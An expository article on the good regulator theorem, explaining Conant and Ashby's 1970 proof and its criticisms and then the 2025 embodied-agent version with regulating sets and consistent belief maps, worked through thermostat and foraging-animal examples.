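# A good regulator theorem for embodied agents, and its statement in Markov categories

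## The 1970 good regulator theorem and its shortcomings

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It concerns what a device or organism must be like to hold some quantity steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system, and offered a short proof.

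In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a different theorem with a similar conclusion. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, then an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as its sensors deliver new values. One reason to want such a theorem was that the 1970 proof does not establish the claim in its paper's title. Another was that researchers in artificial life, a field that studies living behaviour by building simulated and robotic creatures, had produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

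### Regulation and entropy

A thermostat is the usual example of a regulator. The temperature of a room depends on both the weather and the thermostat, which switches heating or cooling on and off. A good thermostat might be one that keeps the room between 19 °C and 25 °C.

Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light differ from shot to shot, and the hunter regulates well if he varies his aim with them so that he always hits. Success here means that the outcome belongs to a set of good outcomes. Conant and Ashby described this criterion, mentioned another based on root-mean-square error, and for their proof adopted a third, that the outcome should have the lowest possible entropy. They liked entropy because it applies even when outcomes can be classified but not measured, as with the species of fish in a trawler's catch.

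Entropy, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If an outcome O takes the value o with probability p(o), its entropy in bits is

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o),

where the sum runs over the values with positive probability. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

The proof needs one property of entropy. Take two possible outcomes, o₁ and o₂, and move some probability from the less likely to the more likely one, leaving everything else alone. The entropy goes down. To see why, let c be the total probability of the pair, which the move does not change, and let H₂(x) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. One can find out the value of O in two stages, by asking whether it is one of the pair and then asking which value it is, and the entropy splits up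 accordingly:

H(O) = H₂(c) + c · H₂(p(o₁)/c) + (1 − c) · H(O, given that it is neither o₁ nor o₂).

Only the middle term changes. H₂ has its peak at x = 1/2 and falls away on both sides, so making the pair more unequal lowers it. (If the two start out equal, a move in either direction will do.)

### The theorem and its proof

The set-up has three variables. V is the system's state, which varies at random with fixed probabilities p(v). Q is the regulator's response. O is the outcome, which a fixed table t determines from the other two, so that o = t(q, v). Conant and Ashby called these S, R and Z, but those letters have other meanings in the 2025 theorem.

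In the proof, a regulator is a set of conditional probabilities p(q | v), one distribution over responses for each state of the system. Together with p(v) and the table, these probabilities determine the distribution of O and hence its entropy H(O). A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(q | v) gives a lower H(O). The theorem is that the *simplest* optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, meaning that for each v, one response occurs with probability 1.

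Most of the proof is devoted to a lemma stating that, under an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome. Suppose instead that in some state v, two responses q₁ and q₂ both have positive probability and lead to different outcomes, o₁ and o₂. We can label them so that o₁ is at least as likely overall as o₂. Making q₁ slightly more probable in state v alone, and q₂ less probable by the same amount, moves probability from o₂ to o₁ and, by the property above, lowers the entropy of O. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal.

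The lemma still allows several responses in the same state, provided they all lead to the same outcome, so Q need not be a function of V. For simplicity, Conant and Ashby pick one of these responses in each state, give it probability 1, and drop the others. This changes no outcome, so the entropy stays at its minimum, and they call a regulator that keeps the extra randomness "unnecessarily complex". The result is a function from V to Q. This function is all they mean by a model here, in the sense that the regulator's actions are the system's actions seen through a mapping.

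A small case with numbers makes the argument easier to check. Let the weather be cold, mild or hot, with probability 1/3 each, and let the regulator heat, idle or cool. The cooling unit cuts out by itself once the room is down to the target temperature, so on a mild day it makes no difference whether it is on. The outcomes are:

| Weather (V) | heat | idle | cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | target | low | low |
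| mild | high | target | target |
| hot | high | high | target |

Five regulators for this room compare as follows.

| Regulator | cold | mild | hot | Outcome probabilities | H(O) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | idle | idle | idle | low 1/3, target 1/3, high 1/3 | 1.585 |
| Erratic | heat | heat or idle, 1/2 each | cool | target 5/6, high 1/6 | 0.650 |
| Plain | heat | idle | cool | target 1 | 0 |
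| Coin-tossing | heat | idle or cool, 1/2 each | cool | target 1 | 0 |
| Two-response | heat | cool | cool | target 1 | 0 |

The erratic regulator does not satisfy the lemma's condition, because on mild days it randomises between two responses with different outcomes. "Target" is already the likelier outcome, so idling more often lowers the entropy. Idling on three mild days out of four lowers it to 0.414 bits, and idling on all of them lowers it to 0 and gives the plain regulator. The coin-tossing regulator also randomises on mild days, but between responses with the same outcome, so it is still optimal, though not the simplest optimal regulator.

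### From the proof to the title

Conant and Ashby concluded that their theorem made model-making compulsory, so that someone designing a regulator for the traffic around an airport, for example, could start by building a model without worrying that another approach would have been better. They also took the theorem to found a "theoretical neurology", reasoning that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

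Many people have accepted Conant and Ashby's claim as stated. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani collects citations of the theorem as a proof that internal models are necessary, from psychology and neuroscience to a paper of advice for new graduate students in robotics. Some of those citing it mean a model that can simulate possible futures, which is far more than the proof provides. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model, and disputes only that this bears on consciousness. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) acknowledges criticism that the theorem's definitions are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish its headline claim, and develops a replacement based on how compressible a regulator makes the world's output.

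The most direct criticism concerns the word "every" in the title. The title is false as it stands, because the coin-tossing regulator in the table is good by the entropy criterion but its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby partly concede this in their comments on the proof, where they allow that some optimal regulators are not models but call these needlessly complex. Virgo and colleagues credit the objection to two blog posts, one by the mathematician John Baez (2016) and one by John Wentworth (2021), who works on the theory of agents. Baez had trouble working out what the hypotheses and conclusion were supposed to be, and eventually stated his own guess at the core of the result.

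According to Thobani, the proof does establish that if a system has a good regulator, then it has at least one whose response is a function of the system's state. Thobani also doubts that a regulator without randomness is the simplest, since a noise-free device may take more work to build than a noisy one. This matters more for organisms than for engineering, because a designer can restrict the search to functions from V to Q without losing anything, but a working regulator found in nature isn't guaranteed to be of the simplest kind.

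Another problem is that the theorem in effect gives the regulator full access to V, because the probabilities p(q | v) allow a separate choice of response for every state of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator receives only the first five. The 1970 proof does not cover this case, because the key step of its lemma changes the regulator's behaviour in only one state. If the regulator cannot distinguish that state from another, its behaviour must change in both, and the change in the second may undo the gain in the first.

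Even the thermostat fits the set-up badly. As a commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, a thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome O, and has no access to the weather. Conant and Ashby called this kind of regulation "error-controlled", because something has to go wrong before the regulator can react. They considered it inferior to "cause-controlled" regulation, in which the regulator draws directly on the source of the disturbance. Their example of cause-controlled regulation is a cow in a stream of icy air, whose skin senses the cold so that its body starts to respond before its blood cools. They maintained that the theorem applies to both arrangements, since the regulator's inputs do not appear in the proof. But letting the response vary freely with V assumes that the regulator can determine V from its inputs. Wentworth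 complains that the paper introduces a problem in which the regulator must act on some input, and then solves an easier one.

The entropy criterion also gives odd results when the regulator has only partial information. Suppose the regulator in the heating example has a sensor that detects only whether the weather is mild or extreme, so it must respond to cold and hot days in the same way. It can no longer reach zero entropy. One of its best options is to heat on extreme days and idle on mild ones, which puts the room on target two days in three and too high on the third, for an entropy of 0.918 bits. If it instead idles on extreme days and heats on mild ones, the room is too cold one day in three, too hot on the other two, and never on target, but the entropy is again 0.918 bits. By Conant and Ashby's criterion the two regulators are equally good. *A Straightforward Explanation* borrows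 a starker case from an earlier explainer by Daniel Scholten, a thermostat that reliably brings the room to 350 °F, and suggests treating low entropy as a necessary or desirable feature of good regulation but not a sufficient one. Thobani suggests, more charitably, that Conant and Ashby may have thought that the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice.

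The most damaging objection to the title is that a function from V to Q is a very weak kind of model. The two-response regulator gives the same response to mild and hot weather, so nobody could recover the weather from its behaviour. In the extreme case the function is constant. Thobani imagines a putting green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole at whatever angle the putter strikes it. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location. It therefore counts as a model of that location, although it carries no information about it. At the opposite extreme, a regulator that receives V as its input can simply return V as its response, and as Wentworth notes, copying an input is not what people usually mean by modelling.

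Before stating the theorem, Conant and Ashby gave a series of definitions of isomorphism, each looser than the one before, and remarked that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. They still believed they had picked out a case worth stating. The theorem is a correct result about random variables, but it constrains only the relation between the system's state and the regulator's response. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses that it implies nothing about what goes on inside the regulator, which is where most readers of Conant and Ashby's title would expect to find the model.

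Wentworth proposed a repair in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives only partial data and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If its response has no unnecessary variation, that response depends on the data only through the posterior distribution over the system's states. In the second, the regulator must store a summary of its data before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If any two different posteriors require different behaviour in at least one task, then the smallest summary that still allows optimal play is equivalent to the posterior.

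This deserves the name "model" much more, because it concerns something the regulator has to retain. The result requires conditions on the tasks and on the economy of the regulator's memory. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later extended the first stage to entropy, a case that Wentworth had left open. Long before that, control theorists had developed the idea in another direction as the internal model principle, which has its own assumptions.

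### Agents with no apparent model

Artificial life challenges the theorem in a different way, through working agents. In 1984 the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles with very simple wiring and surprisingly lifelike behaviour. Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, explain how the basic ones work. Each vehicle has a left and a right sensor at the front, and two wheels with a motor each. In one vehicle, each sensor controls the motor on the opposite side, and a stronger stimulus makes that motor run faster. If there is a lamp to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. It accelerates as it gets closer and eventually crashes into it. In another vehicle, each sensor controls the motor on its own side, and a stronger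 stimulus slows that motor down. With the lamp on the left, the left wheel slows, so the vehicle also turns towards the lamp, but it loses speed as it approaches and stops nearby.

If the goal is to end up close to the lamp, this last vehicle is a good regulator of its own position. It contains two wires but no map or record of where the lamp is.

Later researchers used the same principle to test hypotheses about real animals. Shaikh and Rañó describe a simulated bat, built by Vanderelst and colleagues, whose controller compares the echoes at two ultrasonic sensors and steers towards the side where they are weaker. The bat uses only coarse cues from roughly the first millisecond of echo, and it avoids obstacles without an internal three-dimensional model of its surroundings. A mobile robot with a model of a gecko's hearing and microphones cross-wired to its wheels approached sources of sound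 fairly reliably, without a separate planning stage between sensing and acting.

Randall Beer's agent is a subtler case because it has internal dynamics. Beer evolved a small recurrent neural network to control a simulated body that approaches circles and avoids diamonds. The network's units feed back on each other, so its state carries over from moment to moment. Beer's analysis, published in 2003, went against the natural expectation that something in the network would stand for "circle" or "diamond". Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, quotes his conclusion that the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The distinction emerges over time, and only when the network is in its particular body and the environment where it evolved.

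Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, admired the analysis but doubted how far it would extend. A child playing the same game might make a wrong move, know at once that it was wrong, and be unable to stop. Describing the child seems to require distinguishing what she judges from what she does, whereas Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its behaviour. So there may well be agents that we can't describe without referring to inner representations. But they would not establish the claim in the 1970 title, which covers every good regulator, including simple ones.

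None of these agents refutes the theorem that Conant and Ashby proved. They fall outside its set-up because they have only partial access to their surroundings and their actions affect what they sense next. The lamp-seeking vehicle arguably even passes the 1970 test for a model, since its wheel speeds are a function of the light at its sensors. But if two wires are enough to pass the test, passing it does not support the conclusions that people have drawn from the paper's title. Under a richer notion of model, the title's claim appears to be false of the vehicle. Virgo and colleagues accept that any theorem about *every* good regulator has to account for such agents, and their own does so by allowing the model that an observer attributes to an agent to be trivial.

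## When an agent counts as a good regulator

To cover agents like Braitenberg's vehicles, Virgo and colleagues start from the sensorimotor loop, a common way of describing an embodied agent. In each discrete time step, the agent acts, the environment changes in response, the agent's sensors take some value, and the agent's internal state changes. Roughly, the agent is a good regulator if this loop, given a suitable start, never leaves a set of acceptable states.

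### The agent and its environment

Let A be the set of actions open to the agent and S the set of values its sensors can take. The *agent* is a Moore machine, which consists of a set X of states and two functions:

- a readout r: X → A, which gives the agent's action in each state;
- an update u: X × S → X, which gives the agent's next state from its current state and the sensor value.

The *environment* is a Mealy machine, which consists of a set Y of states and a single evolution function e: Y × A → Y × S. This function takes the environment's current state and the agent's action, and returns the environment's next state together with a sensor value. (Some of the paper's definitions print A and S the other way round in the type of e, but its equations only make sense with the order given here.)

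Terms like "action" and "update" only describe how two systems affect each other, and don't imply a computer program. The lamp-seeking vehicle fits the definition. Its state can be the pair of light levels its sensors last registered. The update replaces the old pair with the new one, and the readout turns the pair into two wheel speeds. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had already modelled agents as Moore machines whose states may change at random. They noted that such machines are far from the most general kind of system, but can represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

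A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, whereas a Mealy machine's output also depends on its current input. If the agent and environment were both Mealy machines, the action could depend on the sensor value and the sensor value on the action within one step, and there might be no consistent pair of values. Making the agent a Moore machine avoids this, because its state determines the action before the sensor value is set. Virgo and colleagues make this choice for convenience and see nothing especially agent-like about Moore machines. Both systems could be Moore machines, but this would be slightly less general, because the environment would have to store the effect of an action in its state before the agent could sense it.

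Letting the two machines act on each other gives the *coupled system*. Its states are the pairs (x, y) in X × Y, and its update map h is

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

The agent's state x determines its action r(x). The environment responds with a new state y′ and a sensor value s, and the agent then moves to state u(x, s). The system is deterministic and has no outside input, so the initial states of the agent and environment determine everything that follows.

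### A foraging animal

In this example, an animal looks for food in two patches, left (L) and right (R). The food is in one of them and never moves. The animal has an energy reserve n, which is 0, 1 or 2. An environment state is a pair (F, n), where F is the location of the food, so Y has six states.

The agent has two states, tryL and tryR, and visits the patch that its state names. If the food is there, the sensor value is "hit", the reserve goes to 2, and the agent stays in the same state. If not, the sensor value is "miss", the reserve falls by 1, and the agent switches to its other state. A reserve of 0 cannot fall further. In symbols, with a for the patch visited,

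e((F, n), a) = ((F, 2), hit) if a = F, and ((F, max(n − 1, 0)), miss) if a ≠ F.

Suppose the food is on the left, the reserve is full, and the agent is in state tryR. It visits the right patch and finds nothing, so the reserve drops to 1 and the agent switches to tryL. The coupled system has moved from (tryR, L, 2) to (tryL, L, 1). On the next step the agent finds the food, and from then on the system stays at (tryL, L, 2).

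In this example, the agent is only the part of the animal that selects a patch. Everything else belongs to the environment Y, including the reserve, even though it is part of the animal's body. The agent's sensor reports only whether the latest visit was a hit, so the agent does not observe the reserve or the location of the food directly.

### The good set

The *good set* G contains the pairs of agent and environment states that count as success. It is a subset of X × Y because success may depend on the agent's state, the environment's state, or both. For a thermostat, success depends only on the room temperature, so G consists of all pairs (x, y) with y in G_Y, the set of environment states with an acceptable room temperature. For an organism that regulates its body temperature, if that temperature is part of its own state, G consists of all pairs with x in G_X, the set of agent states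 with a suitable temperature.

For the foraging animal, G is the set of coupled states with n ≥ 1. Since the reserve belongs to Y, this is a condition on the environment, like the thermostat's good set. If we instead drew the boundary around the whole animal, the reserve would move into X. The coupled system would keep the same twelve states and transitions, and G would contain the same eight states, but G would now be a condition on the agent. The same system can therefore be an example of either the classical or the biological case, depending on where we draw the line between agent and environment. A subset of X × Y can also express goals that depend on both the agent and the environment, for instance that the agent should be trying the patch where the food is.

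Some states in G lead out of it. If the food is on the left, the reserve is 1 and the agent is about to visit the right patch, the animal is still alive but its reserve will be empty one step later. Whether the agent succeeds thus depends on the coupled system's starting state, so the definition of regulation has to account for this.

A set V of coupled states is *forward-closed* if h(v) is in V for every v in V. Once the system is in such a set, it never leaves. A *regulating set* R is a set of coupled states that is non-empty, forward-closed, and a subset of G. The agent is a *good regulator* if at least one regulating set exists. (The letter R also names the right patch, but only in that role inside the example's states.)

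Like Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues take the regulator and the system as given, instead of looking for a regulator to suit the system. They drop the rest of the 1970 criterion, so the regulator doesn't have to minimise entropy and isn't compared with other regulators. The agent has access to the environment only through its sensors.

### Finding the regulating sets

If any regulating sets exist, their union is the largest regulating set. It lies inside G, and it is forward-closed because each of its states belongs to a regulating set that also contains that state's successor.

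With finitely many states, we can find the largest regulating set by deletion. We start with G, delete every state whose successor lies outside it, and repeat this on the remaining set until a round deletes nothing. The final set is forward-closed, since otherwise another round would delete something. The procedure never deletes a state from a regulating set, because the successor of each state in the set is also in the set, so none of them can be the first deleted.

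The table gives the transitions of the foraging example with food on the left. Those with food on the right are the mirror image.

| Coupled state | Sensor value | Next state | In G? | Left after deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (tryL, L, 2) | hit | (tryL, L, 2) | yes | yes |
| (tryL, L, 1) | hit | (tryL, L, 2) | yes | yes |
| (tryL, L, 0) | hit | (tryL, L, 2) | no | no |
| (tryR, L, 2) | miss | (tryL, L, 1) | yes | yes |
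| (tryR, L, 1) | miss | (tryL, L, 0) | yes | no |
| (tryR, L, 0) | miss | (tryL, L, 0) | no | no |

Of the twelve coupled states, eight are in G. The first round deletes (tryR, L, 1) and (tryL, R, 1), and the second round deletes nothing, so the largest regulating set, R₆, has six states. These are the four states with a full reserve and the two states with a reserve of 1 in which the agent is about to visit the correct patch. An agent with a full reserve can make one wrong guess and stay in G, but a wrong guess with a reserve of 1 takes it out of G.

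The same procedure is standard in control theory. Janak and Açıkmeşe (2019), in *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains*, describe a version for any discrete-time system with a fixed rule for the next state, and note that it looks for the set of all starting states from which the system stays safe forever. They also warn that the procedure may never finish. Imagine an animal that can't eat, whose reserve can start at any whole number and falls by 1 at each step. The first round deletes the states with a reserve of 1, the second those with a reserve of 2, and so on. No regulating set exists, but no finite number of rounds will show this. If the procedure is stopped early, the remaining states are only guaranteed to be safe for as many further steps as there have been rounds. With finitely many states the procedure always finishes, because every round but the last deletes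 at least one state.

Biologists draw a similar distinction between states. In Ashby's account of physiology, an organism stays alive as long as certain essential variables remain within bounds. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, call the set of states within those bounds the viability region, and extend it over variables that don't affect the bounds, such as the cell's location. This region corresponds to G. They then separate the states from which the cell will survive from those that are only "transiently viable", where the cell is alive but certain to die. In their example of a bacterium with enough glucose at a reasonable temperature, the whole region can be safe, so G would itself be a regulating set. A yeast cell with glucose but no other nutrients for growth dies from any starting state, so there would be no regulating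 set. The foraging animal is a mixed case, and its two deleted states are the transiently viable ones. McShaffrey and colleagues work in continuous time, where they find trajectories that graze the edge of the viability region and trace them backwards. Deletion also works backwards from the edge, one step per round.

There are fifteen regulating sets, including the largest. With food on the left, the three surviving states form a chain in which (tryR, L, 2) leads to (tryL, L, 1), then to (tryL, L, 2), which leads to itself. A forward-closed set that contains one of these states must contain all the later ones, so it contains the whole chain, the last two states, only the last state, or none of them. The same four options exist with food on the right, which gives sixteen combinations, or fifteen without the empty set.

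One of the fifteen sets, R₂, will be useful later. It consists of the two states in which the agent is at the right patch with a full reserve, (tryL, L, 2) and (tryR, R, 2). Each state is its own successor, so R₂ is easily seen to be forward-closed. Virgo and colleagues give a reason for not always using the largest set, which is that proving a particular set is regulating may be much easier than finding the largest. The choice matters for the theorem because the beliefs that an observer attributes to the agent are derived from R.

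### An agent that always goes left

If we replace the agent with one that has a single state and visits the left patch at every step, whatever its sensor registers, the coupled system has six states (F, n), four of which are in G. The agent always feeds when the food is on the left, but when the food is on the right, the reserve falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0. The first round of deletion therefore removes (R, 1) and the second removes (R, 2), leaving (L, 1) and (L, 2). These two states form a non-empty, forward-closed subset of G, so the agent is a good regulator by the definition, although it starves whenever the food is on the right.

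This follows because the definition requires a regulating set to exist but does not specify which starting states it must contain. Virgo and colleagues write that regulation is possible "given an appropriate initial state". Anything that stays constant throughout a run can therefore take whatever value lets the agent regulate successfully. For example, a thermostat that is permanently switched off is a good regulator if the environment has a state in which the weather stays at 20 °C for ever.

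When conditions change during a run, the agent has to cope with all the changes that follow from its starting state. Suppose the food switches patches every three steps. The agent that always goes left then misses three times in a row in every cycle, which empties even a full reserve, so it has no regulating set. The agent that switches after a miss loses one unit of reserve at each change and recovers it on the next step, so it remains a good regulator.

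A stricter definition could require success from every starting state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a condition of this kind, adapted from control theory, in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Wherever the system starts, it must eventually enter a forward-closed part of the target set and stay there. The agent that always goes left fails this test. The switching agent passes, since it finds the food after at most one miss, even if its reserve is empty for a while. But it passes only because the example lets an animal with an empty reserve eat and recover. If a reserve of 0 meant death, no agent could pass, because a system that starts with a dead animal never reaches the target set. R₆ would be unaffected, since it contains no state with an empty reserve. For organisms that can die, requiring success from every starting state is therefore too strict,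 while requiring only that one workable start exists is very weak.

### Several environments at once

Often the interesting question is whether an agent succeeds in each of several environments without being told which one it is in. The definition can express this if the unknown environment becomes a fixed part of the state. Take a family of environments (Yᵢ, eᵢ), one for each label i, all with the same actions and sensor values. The states of the combined environment are pairs (i, y) with y in Yᵢ, and its evolution function is

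e((i, y), a) = ((i, y′), s), where (y′, s) = eᵢ(y, a).

The label never changes, and it determines which evolution function applies. If each environment has its own good set Gᵢ, the combined good set contains (x, (i, y)) whenever (x, y) is in Gᵢ. One can then require the regulating set to contain at least one starting state for every label.

The foraging example has this form, with the location of the food as the label and the reserve as the rest of the state. The agent that always goes left fails the new requirement, because its largest regulating set has no state with food on the right. For the switching agent, nine of the fifteen regulating sets, including R₆ and R₂, contain a starting state for each location.

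Research on planning under uncertainty uses the same construction. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) considers problems in which experts disagree about how the world works, for example about the population of an endangered bird species. Each expert has a different model, and the aim is to find a single policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. The paper combines the models into one by adding a variable for the environment to the state. An adversary sets this variable at the start, and it then stays fixed.

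Requiring a start for every label is still weaker than it looks, because each start includes the agent's own state, which can be chosen to match the label. Consider an agent with two states, stuckL and stuckR, that visits the patch its state names and never switches. The starts (stuckL, L, 2) and (stuckR, R, 2) form a regulating set that covers both locations, but the agent survives only if its initial state matches the location of the food. R₂ has the same weakness, because the switching agent starts at the correct patch in both of its states and so never uses its ability to switch.

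To exclude such luck, one can require a single agent state x₀ that works for every label, so that for each i there is some y in Yᵢ with (x₀, (i, y)) in R. R₆ satisfies this with either agent state, since it contains all four states with a full reserve. R₂ does not, and neither does any regulating set of the stuck agent. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) builds the same requirement into its set-up. The controller can observe the system's state but not which environment the system is in, and it follows one strategy in all environments, so it cannot begin differently in different ones.

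Bordais and Raskin compare two ways of scoring a strategy. The "universal" value is its probability of success in the worst environment, and the "prior" value is its average probability of success when the environment is drawn at random from a known distribution. If the food is on the left with probability 3/4, and the animal starts with a full reserve, always going left has a prior value of 3/4 and a universal value of 0. If every environment has a nonzero probability, one value is 1 exactly when the other is, because the average can only be 1 if the strategy succeeds with probability 1 in each environment. A definition that requires only that the system stay in G therefore doesn't need to include the probabilities of the environments.

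A definition without probabilities cannot express the cases between possible and guaranteed success. In an example from Bordais and Raskin, a player draws cards from a deck in which one of two card types is twice as common as the other, and has to guess which. The player may draw as often as she likes before guessing. She can never be certain, because any run of draws might be misleading, but with enough draws her chance of being right comes as close to 1 as she wants. In a deterministic environment, the starting state would have to fix all the draws in advance. If the regulating set has to include only one start for each kind of deck, the player can succeed through lucky draws. If it has to include a start for each kind of deck combined with each possible run of draws, every strategy fails. Being right 99 times in 100 falls between these two requirements.

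## Reading an agent's states as beliefs

A regulating set contains pairs of agent and environment states, so an observer who knows that the coupled system is in such a set can learn about the environment by looking at the agent. In the foraging example, R₆ pairs the agent state tryL only with the environment states (L, 1), (L, 2) and (R, 2), so if the system is in R₆ and the agent is in tryL, the environment must be in one of those three. Virgo and colleagues attribute this observer's information to the agent, as what it believes when it is in tryL. To justify the word "belief", they require the attributed beliefs to change from step to step as a careful person's would.

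The approach comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). There, a belief is a probability distribution, and Bayes' theorem determines how it should change. Biehl and Virgo extended this to agents that also act, and take the best actions according to their beliefs. The 2025 theorem uses a simpler kind of belief, a set of states considered possible, without probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues note that such *possibilistic* descriptions of uncertainty are less common than probabilistic ones, but have a long history in control theory, artificial intelligence and automata theory.

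### Updating a set of possibilities

The beliefs are about a Mealy machine (Z, f), with f: Z × A → Z × S, which has the same actions and sensor values as the environment. Virgo and colleagues call this machine the agent's *model*. The model can differ from the true environment (Y, e), though the two are the same in the first examples below.

Imagine a person who knows the function f, and also knows that the current state is somewhere in a set B ⊆ Z, but not where. The person takes an action a. Each state z in B would lead to a definite next state and sensor value, f(z, a), so even before looking at the sensor, the person can list every pair that might result:

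{ (z′, s′) : (z′, s′) = f(z, a) for some z in B }.

The sensor then delivers a particular value s. The person crosses out all pairs with a different sensor value, and the next states in the remaining pairs are the new possibilities:

update(B, a, s) = { z′ ∈ Z : (z′, s) = f(z, a) for some z in B }.

In Bayesian language, B is the prior belief and update(B, a, s) is the posterior.

Suppose the person is in the forager's position, with B = {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 2)}, and visits the left patch. The first two states both lead to ((L, 2), hit), and the third leads to ((R, 1), miss). The posterior is therefore {(L, 2)} after a hit and {(R, 1)} after a miss, so after one visit the person knows exactly where the food is and how much reserve is left. After a hit, the person knows the food is on the left because food on the right would have caused a miss. They also know the reserve is 2, because eating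 fills it whatever its level was before, which merges two of the earlier possibilities into one. Because f is deterministic, possibilities can merge or be ruled out but cannot split, so the posterior never has more members than the prior.

### Consistent belief maps

A *belief map* is a function ψ that assigns a subset of Z to each agent state. The observer reads an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). If ψ(x) has one element, the agent is certain of the environment's state. If ψ(x) is all of Z, the agent is completely uncertain. Any other nonempty subset represents partial knowledge. Virgo and colleagues call the empty set an "absurd" belief and compare it to believing that 0 = 1, because no state of the environment could make it true.

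When an agent in state x receives the sensor value s, the observer attributes the belief ψ(x) to it before the step and ψ(u(x, s)) after it. A person who started with the belief ψ(x) and took the same action, r(x), would have arrived at update(ψ(x), r(x), s). Virgo and colleagues count a belief map as *consistent* if the later belief always includes everything in this posterior, whatever the agent's state and the sensor value:

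update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

If the condition holds, an observer can interpret the agent as having the model (Z, f).

The condition is an inclusion rather than an equation because Virgo and colleagues allow the person to forget. After working out the exact posterior, the person may replace it with any larger set, perhaps because the task no longer requires the details. An agent may also have to forget because each of its states comes with one fixed belief, and an agent with only a few states may have none whose belief is exactly the posterior. Forgetting cannot turn a true belief into a false one, because a larger set still contains the actual state. The condition does forbid dropping a possibility that the evidence has not excluded.

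The left-hand side can be empty even when ψ(x) is not, if none of the states the agent considers possible would have produced the sensor value s. Virgo and colleagues call such a value "subjectively impossible". It may still occur, because the agent's beliefs may be wrong. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the condition then places no restriction on what the agent believes next.

The 2021 paper gives a small example with probabilistic beliefs. A machine has three states and two possible inputs. The observer interprets it as trying to determine which of two hypotheses is true, with each input revealing one of them. One state represents being undecided, and each of the others represents certainty about one hypothesis. From the undecided state, an input sends the machine to the matching certain state, and further inputs of the same kind keep it there. In that state the opposite input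 is subjectively impossible, so the machine may respond to it at random without making the interpretation inconsistent. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor compare this freedom to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They regard their consistency requirement as the weakest they could have chosen, and mention alternatives, such as leaving some states without a belief or adding conditions that would keep beliefs sensible even after an input considered impossible.

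An agent with a non-empty belief always considers at least one sensor value possible, since any state in ψ(x), combined with the agent's action, produces some value. If the agent then receives a value it considers possible, the exact posterior is non-empty, and so is the next belief, because it contains that posterior. An agent that starts with a belief that isn't absurd can therefore reach an absurd one only by receiving a subjectively impossible sensor value.

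Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A map that makes the agent completely uncertain in every state is consistent for any agent and any model, and so is a map that gives it the absurd (empty) belief in every state. The theorem rules out the second map by requiring a non-empty belief in at least one state. It also requires the beliefs to fit the agent's goal.

### What the forager believes

A regulating set R gives a belief map about the true environment, with (Z, f) = (Y, e), by the rule

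ψ(x) = { y ∈ Y : (x, y) is in R }.

Virgo and colleagues prove that this map is consistent for every forward-closed R. For the forager, we can check it by hand. The largest regulating set, R₆, gives

ψ(tryL) = {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 2)} and ψ(tryR) = {(R, 1), (R, 2), (L, 2)}.

When the agent is about to visit the left patch, then, it believes that the reserve is not empty and that, if the food is on the right, the reserve is full. The consistency condition has to hold for two states and two sensor values:

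| Agent state | Sensor value | Exact posterior | Next state | Belief in next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tryL | hit | {(L, 2)} | tryL | {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 2)} |
| tryL | miss | {(R, 1)} | tryR | {(R, 1), (R, 2), (L, 2)} |
| tryR | hit | {(R, 2)} | tryR | {(R, 1), (R, 2), (L, 2)} |
| tryR | miss | {(L, 1)} | tryL | {(L, 1), (L, 2), (R, 2)} |

In each row the exact posterior is a subset of the belief in the next state, so the map is consistent. Under this map, the agent also forgets a lot. The food never moves, so after one hit on the left a person would know for good where it is. But after every hit, the agent goes back to allowing that the food might be on the right. After a miss on the left, it switches to the right patch but still allows that the food might be on the left, where it has just looked.

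The agent retains enough information to keep the animal alive. Its belief always excludes an empty reserve and the dangerous case in which the reserve is down to 1 and the food is in the other patch. An observer could read the agent as less certain by adding (R, 1) to ψ(tryL). But visiting the left patch from that state results in a miss and leads to (R, 0), so the observer would also have to add (R, 0) to ψ(tryR). The new map is consistent, but under it the agent believes that its reserve may already be empty.

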